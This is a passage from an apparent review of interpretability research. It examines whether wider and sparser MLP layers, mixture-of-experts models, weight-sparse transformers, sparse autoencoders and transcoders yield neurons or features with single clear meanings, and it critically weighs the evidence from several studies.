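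| Width ratio | Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | none | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| 4 | 1,024 | none | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| 32 | 8,192 | none | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| 32 | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

With no limit on the number of active neurons, 32 times as many neurons raised the score by 0.10. If we treat the intervals as independent and the errors as roughly normal, the interval for this gain is about 0.03 to 0.18. Increasing the ratio from 4 to 32 raised the score by 0.06, with an interval that includes zero. Limiting the widest of these layers to eight active neurons raised the score by a further 0.20, with an interval of about 0.13 to 0.27. Extra neurons alone therefore made the typical neuron somewhat easier to describe, and limiting the number of active neurons had about twice that effect.

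Korznikov and colleagues attribute the high score of the last model to sparsity rather than width. The comparison between the two models with 8,192 neurons supports this, but the table has no score for a narrow layer limited to eight active neurons. With that limit, the average neuron would be active on 3 percent of tokens in a layer of 256 neurons, compared with 0.1 percent in a layer of 8,192. The narrow layer could still have polysemantic neurons, as the models of Bricken and colleagues did with only one neuron active at a time. Eight active neurons may therefore be enough for clear meanings only when there are thousands of neurons to choose from. Korznikov and colleagues have published all 35 models, so others can score the missing combinations.

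The intervals account for the random choice of 100 neurons but not for differences between training runs. Each combination of width and limit has only one run, and all 35 runs used the same random seed and data order. The scoring also favours strong activations, both in the passages that GPT-4o-mini describes and in the active test passages, so it could easily miss a second meaning that activates a neuron only weakly.

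### What the sparse neurons respond to

The researchers also inspected strong, medium and weak activations of 20 random neurons from the model with 8,192 neurons and a limit of eight. They found a specific concept for each of the 20. One fires when a character has learned a lesson, another on loud noises, and another on "made sure" in sentences that begin "From that day on".

A neuron's weak activations can fit its main pattern less well than its strong ones. One neuron in the fourth layer fires most strongly on the colon or dash before a surprise, as in "something they had never seen before:". At about half its maximum, it fires on words near such a surprise, including the "a" in "something strange - a broken wheel". But at a tenth of its maximum, it fires on "It" in "It was foolish to throw the telephone away" and on "that" in a sentence about a princess who hears that her brother is tired.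 This neuron is active on 0.45 percent of tokens, more than four times the average for its layer.

The same model makes many predictions with very few neurons. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", it gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. When Korznikov and colleagues kept 11 neurons and set all the others to zero, the probability stayed at 96 percent of its original value. When they removed only those 11, it fell to 20 percent. For 15 of the 16 prompts they tried, a circuit of at most 50 neurons kept 95 percent of the original probability. The median circuit had 12 neurons.

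Some of these circuits leave out other neurons that can support the same prediction. For a prompt that ends with "mirror", three neurons were enough to keep 96 percent of the probability, but removing those three still left 90 percent. Arora and colleagues needed 100 to 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. We can't tell how much of the difference in circuit size comes from sparsity and how much from the simple text without circuits from an ordinary story model of the same size.

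### The price of sparsity

Korznikov and colleagues fitted a formula to the validation losses of all 35 models. With r for the width ratio, it is

loss = 1.696 · r^(−0.038) · k^(−0.015)

Doubling the width lowers the predicted loss by 2.6 percent, and doubling the number of active neurons lowers it by 1 percent. To go from 64 active neurons to eight without a higher loss, a layer therefore has to be wider by a factor of

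8^(0.015/0.038) ≈ 2.3

The researchers call this a moderate expansion and see it as a route to larger interpretable models. But the expansion is larger when compared with an ordinary layer. The model with a ratio of 32 and eight active neurons has about the same loss as the model with a ratio of 4 and no limit on active neurons, so the sparse layers need eight times as many neurons to match the ordinary ones.

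The formula is approximate. It predicts a loss of 1.44 for the main sparse model, whose actual loss is 1.466, and this gap is about two-thirds of the predicted effect of doubling the width. The table of losses is also almost a rank-one matrix, which the researchers take as a sign that the effects of width and sparsity multiply. This is weak evidence, because any table of nearly equal numbers is close to rank one, and according to the formula even a 64-fold increase in width changes the loss by only 15 percent.

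Very wide, very sparse layers also have more dead neurons, which Korznikov and colleagues define as those active on fewer than one in a million validation tokens. With a limit of eight, 3.5 percent of neurons are dead at a ratio of 32 and 22.9 percent at a ratio of 64. Doubling the width therefore adds 8,192 neurons to each layer but increases the number of live neurons by only about 4,700. There were this many dead neurons even though training assigned new random weights every 1,000 steps to neurons that hardly ever fired.

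### Compressing a wide layer into a narrow one

If polysemantic neurons arise because a layer has too few neurons, compressing a wide layer with clear neurons into a narrow one should produce them. Korznikov and colleagues tested this with the middle layer of their main sparse model, which has 8,192 neurons with at most eight active. An ordinary ReLU layer with 1,024 neurons, trained to reproduce the sparse layer's output from the same input, reached a normalized squared error of 0.078.

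If we count each sparse neuron as one feature, there are 8,192 features, while the narrow layer has 1,024 neurons and the residual stream has 256 dimensions. Even if every feature used only one neuron, each neuron in the narrow layer would have to represent eight features on average.

To measure how activity in the narrow layer is distributed when a given sparse neuron is active, the researchers averaged each narrow-layer neuron's activation over all tokens that activate the sparse neuron, then scaled the averages to add up to 1. About 20 of the 1,024 narrow-layer neurons accounted for 80 percent of the total. Conversely, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80 percent of each narrow-layer neuron's total.

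The number of features per neuron largely follows from the number of neurons per feature. If each of 8,192 features uses 20 neurons, there are 163,840 links between features and neurons, or 160 for each of the 1,024 neurons. The shortage of neurons accounts for only a factor of eight in that 160, and the remaining factor of 20 comes from spreading each feature over about 20 neurons. The toy networks of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also spread each feature over a set of five to seven neurons.

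In one clear example of this mixing, the four sparse neurons that contribute most to a neuron in the narrow layer help predict body parts after "own", verbs after "they", "again" or "in" after "together", and expressions of time after "upon". The weights show the same kind of mixing. Korznikov and colleagues averaged the reading vectors of the sparse neurons that contribute to a given neuron, giving larger contributions more weight. This average had a typical cosine similarity of 0.60 with the neuron's actual reading vector, compared with 0.15 when they shuffled the contributions. The writing vectors gave similar results.

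A neuron that draws on 150 sparse neurons may have fewer than 150 unrelated meanings, because several of the sparse neurons may respond to related things. Also, if two sparse neurons often fire on the same tokens, a narrow-layer neuron that responds to one of them will seem, with this method, to draw on both.

This also complicates the finding that sparse neurons that fire together share more of their narrow-layer neurons. Korznikov and colleagues measured the difference between two sparse neurons' shares on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The average difference was 0.29 for pairs that fire together far more often than chance and 0.44 for pairs that tend not to fire together. Some of the similarity in the first group is automatic, because the two neurons' shares are averaged over some of the same tokens.

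If two sparse neurons had the main 80 percent of their shares on entirely different narrow-layer neurons, their difference would be at least 0.6. The value of 0.44 is lower, so even sparse neurons that seldom fire together must often have some of their main narrow-layer neurons in common. Some narrow-layer neurons are probably active for a large fraction of the features, like the broadly active neurons that Jermyn and colleagues found in toy networks.

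### What the compression test assumes

The test shows that a shortage of neurons can produce polysemantic neurons when the features come from training on text instead of an artificial list. It doesn't show that a shortage is why neurons in ordinary language models are polysemantic, because the researchers created the shortage in the test themselves. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, stresses that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models.

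A useful control would be an ordinary layer with 8,192 neurons, trained to imitate the same sparse layer. If its neurons were also mixed, compression would not be the main cause. There is already a hint of this in the story models, where the ordinary model with 8,192 neurons per layer scored only 0.667, while the sparse model with the same number of neurons scored 0.866. The ordinary model may represent more features than the sparse one, but it may also share neurons without needing to, as some toy networks do.

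The test also assumes that the sparse neurons are the right features. Their score of 0.866 is high but not perfect, and the test counts a sparse neuron that mixes two meanings as one feature. The narrow layer also learned only to match another layer's output, not to predict the next token.

Korznikov and colleagues used the same sparse layer to check tools for estimating how many features a model has. They trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder, each with 8,192 features and eight active at a time, as in the layer itself. For each real neuron, they looked for the learned feature with the most similar writing vector. The average cosine similarity was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.46 for the autoencoder. The transcoder also did better with other limits on the number of active features and with two other ways of enforcing sparsity. But even with the correct number of features, neither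 tool recovered the neurons exactly, so feature counts deserve some caution when the true number is unknown.

### How far the two studies agree

Wider ordinary layers scored better in both studies. The chess result could come entirely from choosing the best of more neurons, but the story result can't, which is some evidence that the typical neuron improves too. The improvement is small relative to the extra width. Neither study produced an ordinary layer in which most neurons had one clear meaning.

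The evidence on sparsity is less consistent. Limiting the number of active neurons helped greatly in the story models but gave mixed results in the chess models. Differences in scoring may explain part of this. Coverage measures only the 768 properties that the researchers chose, so a neuron that detects only threats to the queen would count as a failure. For the story models, GPT-4o-mini could describe any pattern it recognized. Eight or 16 active neurons may also be too few to represent the pieces on a chessboard, while a children's story may need fewer features at each token.

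A third experiment from 2026, described in *Everyone Was Right*, gives limited support for an effect of width, though it used simple MLPs instead of transformers. The networks were trained on an artificial language in which some information is specific to an item and some belongs to its whole class. In networks with ReLU, the two kinds of information shared directions less as the hidden layer became wider. Wider layers also encoded more of the interaction between item and class. A wider layer may use its extra capacity both to separate what it already represents and to represent more. The experiment measured directions in the hidden layer, so it doesn't show whether single neurons became less polysemantic.

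Other kinds of width are also easy to confuse with MLP width. The models in *TopK Language Models* have a wider residual stream but MLP layers of the usual width, which lowers the ratio n/d. If such a model has clearer units, that is little evidence about the effect of adding neurons to the MLP layer.

### How many neurons ordinary models use at a time

Other researchers have measured how larger models use added width without studying what the neurons represent. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2022) studied T5, a family of Google language models with ReLU neurons. In a T5 model with 3,072 neurons per layer, an average of 2.7 percent, or about 83 neurons, were active on a given token. Before training, about 50 percent were active.

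They then trained T5 models that differed only in the MLP width n. In wider layers, a smaller percentage of neurons was active, but more neurons were active in total. So a wider layer doesn't just activate the same small number of neurons from a larger pool. More active neurons also cause more interference in the residual stream. Doubling the number of neurons that write in random directions typically increases the interference by about 40 percent.

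Few active neurons don't necessarily mean that the neurons have learned specific features. Li and colleagues trained image models on random labels, and later on images made of random pixels, and fewer than 10 percent of neurons were active in every layer. They suggest that sparsity comes partly from how training starts. With squared error, the gradient for an activation a_i is

c_i · (y − target) = a_i |c_i|² + Σ_{j≠i} a_j (c_i · c_j) − c_i · target

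where c_i is the neuron's writing vector. When the writing vectors are random, the last two terms average to zero. The first is always positive for an active neuron, so training lowers the activation on average. Li and colleagues prove a similar result for cross-entropy. Both results apply only at the start of training, while the writing vectors are still independent of the target.

Models also differ in whether they use all their neurons. In a sample of about 410,000 tokens, every neuron in the first layer of a trained T5 model fired at least once, and 93.5 percent fired on fewer than a tenth of the tokens. The other layers were similar. In some layers of the largest OPT model, however, most neurons never fired, even on a much larger sample.

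Newer models show a similar trend with size, though these comparisons don't isolate width. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues studied gated models, whose activations are rarely exactly zero, in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025). They set the smallest activations to zero and found the largest share they could remove while keeping 99 percent of the model's accuracy. This share tended to be higher in larger Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. *BitSparse* (2026) reports that about 82 percent of neurons are inactive in a model with 162 million parameters and 93 percent in one with 8 billion, both with squared ReLU. The larger model also has a different architecture, so the difference can't be attributed to its width.

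### How many directions the activations use

Many neurons can be active but form few different patterns. A thousand neurons that always fire together, for example, carry no more information than one. In *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, Jha and Reagen (2025) measured how many different patterns the neurons form in Llama-style models with 70, 130 and 250 million parameters. They trained each size with eight width ratios between 1 and 8, with d fixed at 512 for the smallest model and 768 for the others.

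They calculated how much the activations of a layer vary along each of n perpendicular directions. If λ_i is the variance along direction i and p_i is its share of the total, they define

hard rank = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

soft rank = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

The hard rank and the soft rank both equal 100 if 100 directions have the same variance and the rest have none. But if one direction has half of the variance and 100 others share the other half equally, the hard rank is about 4 and the soft rank is 20. The soft rank is higher because it gives more weight to the many weak directions, while the hard rank mostly counts the few strongest ones.

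| Parameters | Hard rank at ratio 1 | Ratio 4 | Ratio 8 | Soft rank at ratio 1 | Ratio 4 | Ratio 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 11 | 13 | 46 | 112 | 338 | 975 |
| 130 million | 14 | 25 | 53 | 135 | 582 | 1,257 |
| 250 million | 20 | 29 | 80 | 221 | 717 | 1,777 |

Over the eight widths, the soft rank grew almost in proportion to width, following a power law with an exponent between 0.87 and 1.07. The hard rank grew more slowly, with exponents between 0.41 and 0.60. Jha and Reagen conclude that wider layers mainly gain weak directions, while the number of strong ones soon stops growing.

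The evidence for the second half of this conclusion is weak. For the 70-million-parameter model, the exponent for the hard rank is 0.45 ± 0.78, which is consistent with anything from a slight decline to growth faster than the width. The margins of error for the other two models also include an exponent of 1. In the table, the hard rank more than doubles between ratios of 4 and 8 in all three models, so it doesn't seem to have stopped growing.

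The soft rank also shows that the nonlinearity uses the added neurons. At a ratio of 4, the soft rank is smaller than d, but at a ratio of 8 it is larger than d in all three models, which would be impossible without the nonlinearity.

Extra width can also be wasted. When Jha and Reagen moved the normalization step of the 250-million-parameter model to after each block, training failed at ratios of 2.67 and 4. Nearly all the variance ended up in one or two directions. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was above 1,400, compared with 27 at a ratio of 1. Normalizing the MLP weights prevented this collapse, and the wider models then did better than the narrow one.

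Weak directions may still be useful, because rare features produce little variance. For example, a layer could have ten neurons that are each on half the time and 1,000 that are each on for one token in 1,000, all independent and with an activation of 1 when on. Its hard rank would be only about 20 and its soft rank about 68, even though all 1,010 neurons could be monosemantic. If the extra neurons in a wider layer represented rare features, the result would be much like the growth in weak directions that Jha and Reagen found.

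But a layer of polysemantic neurons could produce the same ranks, because rotating all the activation vectors together mixes the neurons and leaves both ranks unchanged. These measurements show that trained models spread their activations over more directions as the MLP layer gets wider, but not whether those directions line up with individual neurons.

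## Other ways to obtain a wide layer with few active neurons

Korznikov and colleagues got their clearest neurons from a wide layer that computed thousands of activations and kept only eight. Other methods also produce a layer with many neurons, few of which matter at a time. Some change the model's activation function, its division into experts or its number of nonzero weights before training. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders leave the model unchanged and add a wide layer after it is trained.

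### Neurons that compete

In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues kept the number of neurons the same and changed the activation function. GELU multiplies each neuron's input z_i by a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on z_i. Their softmax linear unit, or SoLU, uses a number that depends on the inputs to all the neurons:

SoLU(z)_i = z_i · e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

Neurons with large inputs suppress the others. In a layer of four neurons, the inputs (4, 1, 4, 1) become roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). The input vector (4, 0, 0, 0) hardly changes, while (2, 2, 2, 2), which has the same norm, shrinks to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A feature therefore has more effect if it drives one neuron strongly than if it drives many neurons weakly.

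SoLU alone made a model perform like an ordinary one 30 to 50 percent smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. Elhage and colleagues eliminated this loss by adding another normalization step right after the activation function. Models of up to 50 billion parameters then performed like ordinary models with 0.95 to 1.05 times as many parameters.

Some of the researchers read about 20 passages that strongly activated each neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from. After a minute or two, they marked it as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80 percent of the strongest activations. They rated 60 neurons from each model, at five model sizes. In models with up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35 to 60 percent. In the 64-layer model, the share was 33 percent without SoLU and 42 percent with it. With only 60 neurons per model,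 that difference could easily be due to chance, since its 95 percent interval is about −8 to 26 percentage points.

The extra normalization makes these ratings harder to interpret. Apart from a learned rescaling, it gives every activation vector the same length, so it can undo SoLU's suppression. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, if one neuron has an input of 4 and the rest 0, SoLU produces a single activation of 0.21. If instead 16 neurons have an input of 1 and the rest 0, SoLU reduces each 1 to 0.003, and the activation vector is 20 times shorter. Normalization then makes the two vectors equally long. A feature spread over many neurons can therefore reach later layers at full strength, as long as no feature with its own neuron is active at the same time.

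The raters looked at activations before normalization, where such features are almost invisible. To see what they had missed, one of the researchers took a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", and sorted about 1,000 examples from before and after normalization. Among weak activations, unrelated text was much more common after normalization. He did this informally and knew which group each example came from, but he thought the effect was too large to be an illusion.

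Elhage and colleagues take the loss and recovery of performance as circumstantial evidence that the model needs features in superposition. But normalization can also help training in other ways, which is why they had originally added it. They also later became more pessimistic about their ratings, because the strongest activations reveal little about the weaker ones, especially in a model designed to make strong activations clear. In the chess models of Yang and colleagues, SoLU neurons had lower coverage than GELU neurons (0.306 against 0.356).

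### Experts as one wide layer

A mixture-of-experts layer consists of M small MLP layers, the experts, with D neurons each. A router scores the experts for each token, and only the k experts with the highest scores process it. If a_j is the list of activations in expert j, W_j is its output matrix and g_j is its weight from the router, the layer's output is

y = g_1 W_1 a_1 + g_2 W_2 a_2 + … + g_M W_M a_M

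with g_j = 0 for every expert that the router leaves out. Now place the output matrices side by side and stack the scaled activations into one long list:

W = [W_1 W_2 … W_M], a = (g_1 a_1, g_2 a_2, …, g_M a_M)

Multiplying out W · a gives the same sum, so y = W · a. As Yang and colleagues point out, the layer is therefore equivalent to one wide MLP layer with MD neurons, at most kD of which are nonzero. With eight experts of 2,048 neurons each and two in use, the wide layer has 16,384 neurons, and at least 12,288 of them contribute zero. The model saves computation by not calculating those zeros.

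The neurons switch off in blocks, though, rather than one by one as in the story models. If the router doesn't select a neuron's expert, the neuron contributes nothing, however well its reading vector matches the token. Within a selected expert, any number of neurons can be active. When Yang and colleagues used GELU in their experts, an average of about 4,091 of the 4,096 available neurons had nonzero activations.

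Neurons inside an expert can therefore be polysemantic for the same reasons as in any other layer. If 100,000 features were divided evenly among the eight experts, each expert would have to represent 12,500 features with 2,048 neurons. Features that occur in many kinds of text, such as a noun being plural, may need neurons in several experts, which leaves fewer neurons for the rest. Routing does prevent some combinations. If Korean text and HTTP requests always go to different experts, no neuron can respond to both. But the usual router learns to reduce the model's loss, and the tokens it sends to one expert need not share a subject.

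*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) reports that toy networks with experts were consistently more monosemantic than those without. These networks stored only artificial features, as in the first experiments on superposition, so it was unclear whether the result would apply to language models.

### The MoE-X model

Yang and colleagues tried to make neurons inside experts clearer with a model called MoE-X. Its experts use ReLU, and its router prefers experts in which few neurons will be active. Counting the active neurons would mean running every expert, so the router estimates their number. Suppose an expert's weights for residual coordinate i are normally distributed across its neurons, with mean μ_i and standard deviation σ_i. The inputs to its neurons then have mean μ = Σ μ_i x_i and variance σ² = Σ σ_i² x_i², and the expected number of active neurons is

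D · Φ(μ/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is below t. If μ is zero, half of the neurons should be active, and if μ is −2σ, only 2.3 percent should be.

The table shows how each change affected the chess scores. Coverage rates the best neuron for each board property, and reconstruction measures how well the high-precision neurons together describe the board.

| Layer | Neurons | Coverage | Reconstruction |
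|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with GELU | 4,096 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Ordinary experts | 16,384 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| Experts with the new router | 16,384 | 0.404 | 0.740 |
| Experts with ReLU | 16,384 | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| MoE-X (both changes) | 16,384 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Dividing the layer into experts accounts for nearly all the gain in coverage, though part of that gain may come from having four times as many neurons to choose from. ReLU accounts for most of the further gain in reconstruction, while the new router adds only about 0.01. MoE-X and the ordinary model had almost the same validation loss, 0.211 and 0.213. MoE-X also had an advantage because its training began from the weights of an ordinary model.

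The scoring may understate the benefit of experts. If an expert handles a quarter of all tokens, its neurons can detect only a quarter of the occurrences of a property that is spread evenly over tokens. Even with perfect precision, their F1 for that property can't exceed 0.4. Reconstruction can combine neurons from several experts, which may be why it improved more than coverage.

Yang and colleagues also trained language models on web text. The small MoE-X model had a perplexity of 19.4 on one test set, compared with 22.8 for GPT-2 small and 18.4 for a model with ordinary experts. Both models with experts used about 180 million parameters per token, while GPT-2 small used 124 million. They then tested automatic descriptions of 1,000 randomly chosen neurons, using examples from every tenth of each neuron's activation range, so the test took weak activations into account, unlike the SoLU ratings.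 The neurons of the small MoE-X model were about as easy to describe as the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2 small, and those of a larger MoE-X model were easier.

### Experts with one neuron each

A model can also switch neurons on and off individually if each expert is a single neuron. PEER, a model of this kind, scored below the ordinary model in the chess comparison on both coverage (0.323) and reconstruction (0.426), so smaller experts evidently don't guarantee clearer neurons.

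Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, changed the PEER design and removed the activation function from the neurons. The router selects eight neurons per channel (a layer has several parallel channels), and each channel outputs

y = Σ g_i (r_i · x) c_i

where the sum runs over the selected neurons and g_i is the router's score for neuron i. Selecting the highest scores makes the layer nonlinear. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, adding an activation function raised the perplexity from 18.2 to between 20.6 and 21.1.

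The largest models use less than 0.1 percent of their MLP parameters for each token. When trained with the same number of arithmetic operations, they matched or outperformed models with ordinary layers or larger experts. Schug notes that the number of operations doesn't translate directly into training time, because current hardware works best with dense matrices.

Once the router has chosen its neurons and their scores, each channel multiplies the stream by a matrix of rank at most eight. Schug compared these matrices in a four-layer model trained on children's stories by measuring how similar the router's scores were. For the word "dog", the most similar cases included "bunny", "kitten" and "mouse". He also took sentences such as "The turtle was" and replaced the router's scores with those from a sentence about another noun, which moved the prediction moderately towards the other noun's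 adjective.

These tests concern groups of neurons, so the individual neurons could still be polysemantic. The router may make this more likely. To limit the compute needed to choose among a million neurons, it computes two lists of 1,000 scores and combines one score from each list for every neuron. Neurons that share a score tend to switch on together. PEER uses the same method, and Yang and colleagues suspect it explains PEER's low interpretability scores.

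### Neurons in standard expert models

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tested whether expert models not designed for interpretability have clearer neurons. They trained sparse probes for 58 concepts, including parts of speech and elements of LaTeX and program code, on 12 models, some with experts and some without. In many expert models, a probe that read a single neuron did almost as well as one that read 64. In ordinary models, single-neuron probes often did badly, and accuracy rose as probes read more neurons.

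The difference was greater in models that use a smaller share of their experts. Neurons in Mixtral-8x7B, which uses a quarter of its experts for each token, did worse than those in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6 percent. The number of parameters doesn't explain the advantage, since OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, outperformed the dense OLMo model, which has 7 billion.

However, the method favours expert models. Herbst and colleagues tested each neuron only on tokens that the router had sent to its expert, so, as they acknowledge, the router had already done some of the sorting. If most of those tokens have the concept, even a neuron that is always active gets a high F1 score.

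Herbst and colleagues then reported the best result over every expert in every layer. The initial sample for each concept had 5,000 tokens. In a model that uses 6 percent of its experts, an average expert would receive about 300 of these, with a quarter of them, about 75, in the test set. With so few tokens and so many experts to choose from, some neurons will score well by luck. Sparser models tend to have more experts and fewer tokens per expert, so this bias could produce part of the trend they found.

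A fairer comparison would test neurons in the ordinary models on similarly filtered tokens or, as Yang and colleagues did, count an expert neuron as inactive whenever the router leaves it out. Even then, the probes wouldn't show what else these neurons respond to. Herbst and colleagues don't claim that experts are fully monosemantic.

### Removing most of the weights

Another approach is to limit connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also kept a quarter of the activations at each point in the model, a much milder limit than keeping eight neurons out of thousands.

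A neuron with few connections can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream. This makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many coordinates, which a model with dense weights can do without penalty. Sparse weights also give the coordinates a special status that they lack in an ordinary transformer, because rotating the stream would make the sparse weight matrices dense.

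Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a single or a double quotation mark should close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well with every other neuron and channel fixed at its average activation. The circuits in a sparse model had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. They didn't necessarily have a sixteenth as many neurons, because ten channels and ten neurons have 100 connections between them in a dense model, but only about six if one weight in 16 is nonzero.

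The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections. Each node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where the model reads or writes a residual coordinate. One neuron in the first MLP layer is positive for both kinds of opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string. The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model, so most of their connections serve other purposes. Only some of the nodes have the same meaning across the whole training data.

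These two neurons have the same pattern as the rotated features for cat and car, where one neuron fired for both and the other had opposite signs for the two. The pattern is easy to interpret here because "an opening quotation mark" and "which kind of quotation mark" are both useful properties. Whether a neuron looks polysemantic can depend on which properties we treat as basic.

Another circuit counts nested lists by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. Long lists did cause this error, both in that model and in dense models of similar ability.

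For a fixed total number of weights, making more of them zero gives smaller circuits but a higher loss. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed gives smaller circuits and a lower loss. A wider model has more possible positions for the same number of nonzero weights, and each neuron has fewer of them. The wider models in this comparison had a wider residual stream as well as wider MLP layers, so it doesn't isolate the effect of extra neurons.

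Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions. They suggest that much wider models might fix this, or that a little superposition may be useful.

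*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined the remaining connections one at a time. In weight-sparse models, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models.

### Adding width after training

A sparse autoencoder adds the wide layer to a finished model. Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. If a is the vector of their activations, the autoencoder computes

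f = ReLU( W_e (a − b_d) + b_e )

a′ = b_d + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + …

Each f_i is the activation of one learned feature, and d_i is that feature's direction in the space of the 512 neurons. Training minimizes the squared difference between a and a′ plus a penalty on the sum of the f_i. The penalty keeps most of the f_i at zero. Predicting tokens with cross-entropy creates an incentive to merge features, which the squared error avoids. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with 1 to 256 times as many features as the layer has neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors.

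One feature in the autoencoder with 4,096 features responds to Arabic script. This script makes up only 0.13 percent of the training tokens, but 81 percent of the tokens that activate the feature and 98 percent of those that activate it strongly. The feature's direction has coefficients of at least 0.1 in magnitude on 27 neurons. Someone who looked only at individual neurons would have missed the feature, because even the neuron whose activations match it best responds to a mixture of languages other than English, of which Arabic script is a small part.

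Bricken and colleagues chose this example partly because they could check it against a list of Arabic characters, so it doesn't represent the typical feature. In a broader comparison, they trained a second transformer with a different random seed and looked for the closest match to each feature and neuron. The median correlation was 0.72 for features and 0.46 for neurons. This suggests features are more reproducible, though each feature had 4,096 possible matches and each neuron had only 512.

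### Features that split

As an autoencoder gets wider, its features divide into finer ones. With 512 features, one responded to base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits. With 4,096 features, three did: one responded more to letters, one more to digits, and one to base64 that encodes ordinary text. With 16,384 features, there were many more. Similarly, a feature for "the" in mathematical writing divided into several, including one for "the" in texts on machine learning.

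Extra width can go towards finer distinctions before new subjects, because splitting a common feature can reduce the error more than adding a rare one. Suppose two contexts produce activation vectors of length 1, 20 degrees apart. A single feature halfway between them leaves a squared error of sin²(10°), or about 0.03, whenever either one occurs. If the two contexts together make up 1 percent of tokens, splitting the feature lowers the average error by 0.0003. Adding a feature for an unrelated context that occurs on 0.01 percent of tokens, and that the autoencoder has missed completely, lowers it by 0.0001, a third as much.

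Bricken and colleagues suggest that there is an ideal set of features containing tight clusters of similar ones, and that a small autoencoder summarizes each cluster with a few broader features. If so, the right number of features matters less than it seems, because an autoencoder of any width gives a usable description at its own level of detail. The features don't always divide neatly, though, since some merge as others split.

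Real neurons can split too. Elhage and colleagues found a SoLU neuron for hexadecimal text in a small model and separate neurons for particular hexadecimal characters in a larger one.

### Transcoders

An autoencoder describes the activations of the MLP neurons but doesn't replace them. To find out why one of its features is active, we still have to trace the calculation through the original neurons. A transcoder takes the MLP layer's input x and reproduces its output:

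y ≈ W_dec · ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc) + b_dec

A transcoder is trained to imitate an MLP layer and has the same equation as one, but it usually has more neurons than the original and a penalty or limit that keeps few of them active. The transcoder that Turner and colleagues used to study interference weights had a width ratio of 16, compared with 4 for the original layer. Because a transcoder's features read from and write to the residual stream, researchers can calculate the virtual weights between features.

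A transcoder can reproduce a layer's output without responding to the same cues. Suppose two cues always occur together in the training text and the original layer responds to the first. A transcoder that responds to the second would reproduce the output just as well, and the error would appear only on text that contains one cue without the other. In the test by Korznikov and colleagues, even a transcoder with the right number of features recovered the known neurons only imperfectly.

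### Objections to the wide copies

The copies leave out part of what the model computes. When Yang and colleagues inserted a sparse autoencoder into the residual stream of GPT-2 small, perplexity rose from 22.8 to 31.6. This is an increase in loss of 0.33 nats, slightly more than the 0.28 nats that separate GPT-2 small from GPT-2 medium, which is almost three times larger.

Such errors don't invalidate what researchers learn about individual features. To test the Arabic feature, Bricken and colleagues subtracted only its contribution from the activations and left everything else in place, including what the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The error is more serious for a complete account of the layer, because nobody knows what the missing part represents. A wider autoencoder can reduce the error, but it also has more features to interpret.

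The penalty on activity causes a different problem, known as absorption, when one feature always comes with another. Suppose the prefix "al-" adds a vector c to the activations and Arabic script in general adds p, where c and p are perpendicular and have length 1. Accurately describing an "al-" token takes both features at strength 1, for a penalty of 2. An autoencoder can instead keep the general Arabic feature off and use one feature with direction (p + c)/√2 at strength 1.41, which gives an equally exact reconstruction with a penalty of only 1.41. Training therefore favours a general Arabic feature that is unexpectedly off for some Arabic tokens. Schug argues more broadly that sparsity is hard to reconcile with features that form a hierarchy.

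The Arabic feature has exceptions of this kind. In a sample of text, it did not fire on five instances of "al-", and another Arabic feature fired on exactly those tokens. Bricken and colleagues reply, in effect, that such features have to be read together. Together, the features cover what a single one misses, but the general concept no longer has its own unit.

Readable features may also reflect the text more than the model. A layer with random weights still responds differently to different tokens, and Hänni and colleagues proved that a wide random layer makes combinations of its inputs readable. An autoencoder trained on such a layer might find features that are easy to describe even though the model has learned nothing. A high score for descriptions is therefore weak evidence that the features reflect what a model has learned, unless the same procedure gives a lower score on a model with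 random weights.

Bricken and colleagues recognized this danger and tested what their features do. The autoencoder is trained only on the layer's activations, without information about how they affect the output. Yet removing the Arabic feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic script, which wouldn't happen if the feature were only a pattern in the text. Such a test is a good answer for the features that have passed it, but not for those that have only a high description score.

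### What the original layer may be doing instead

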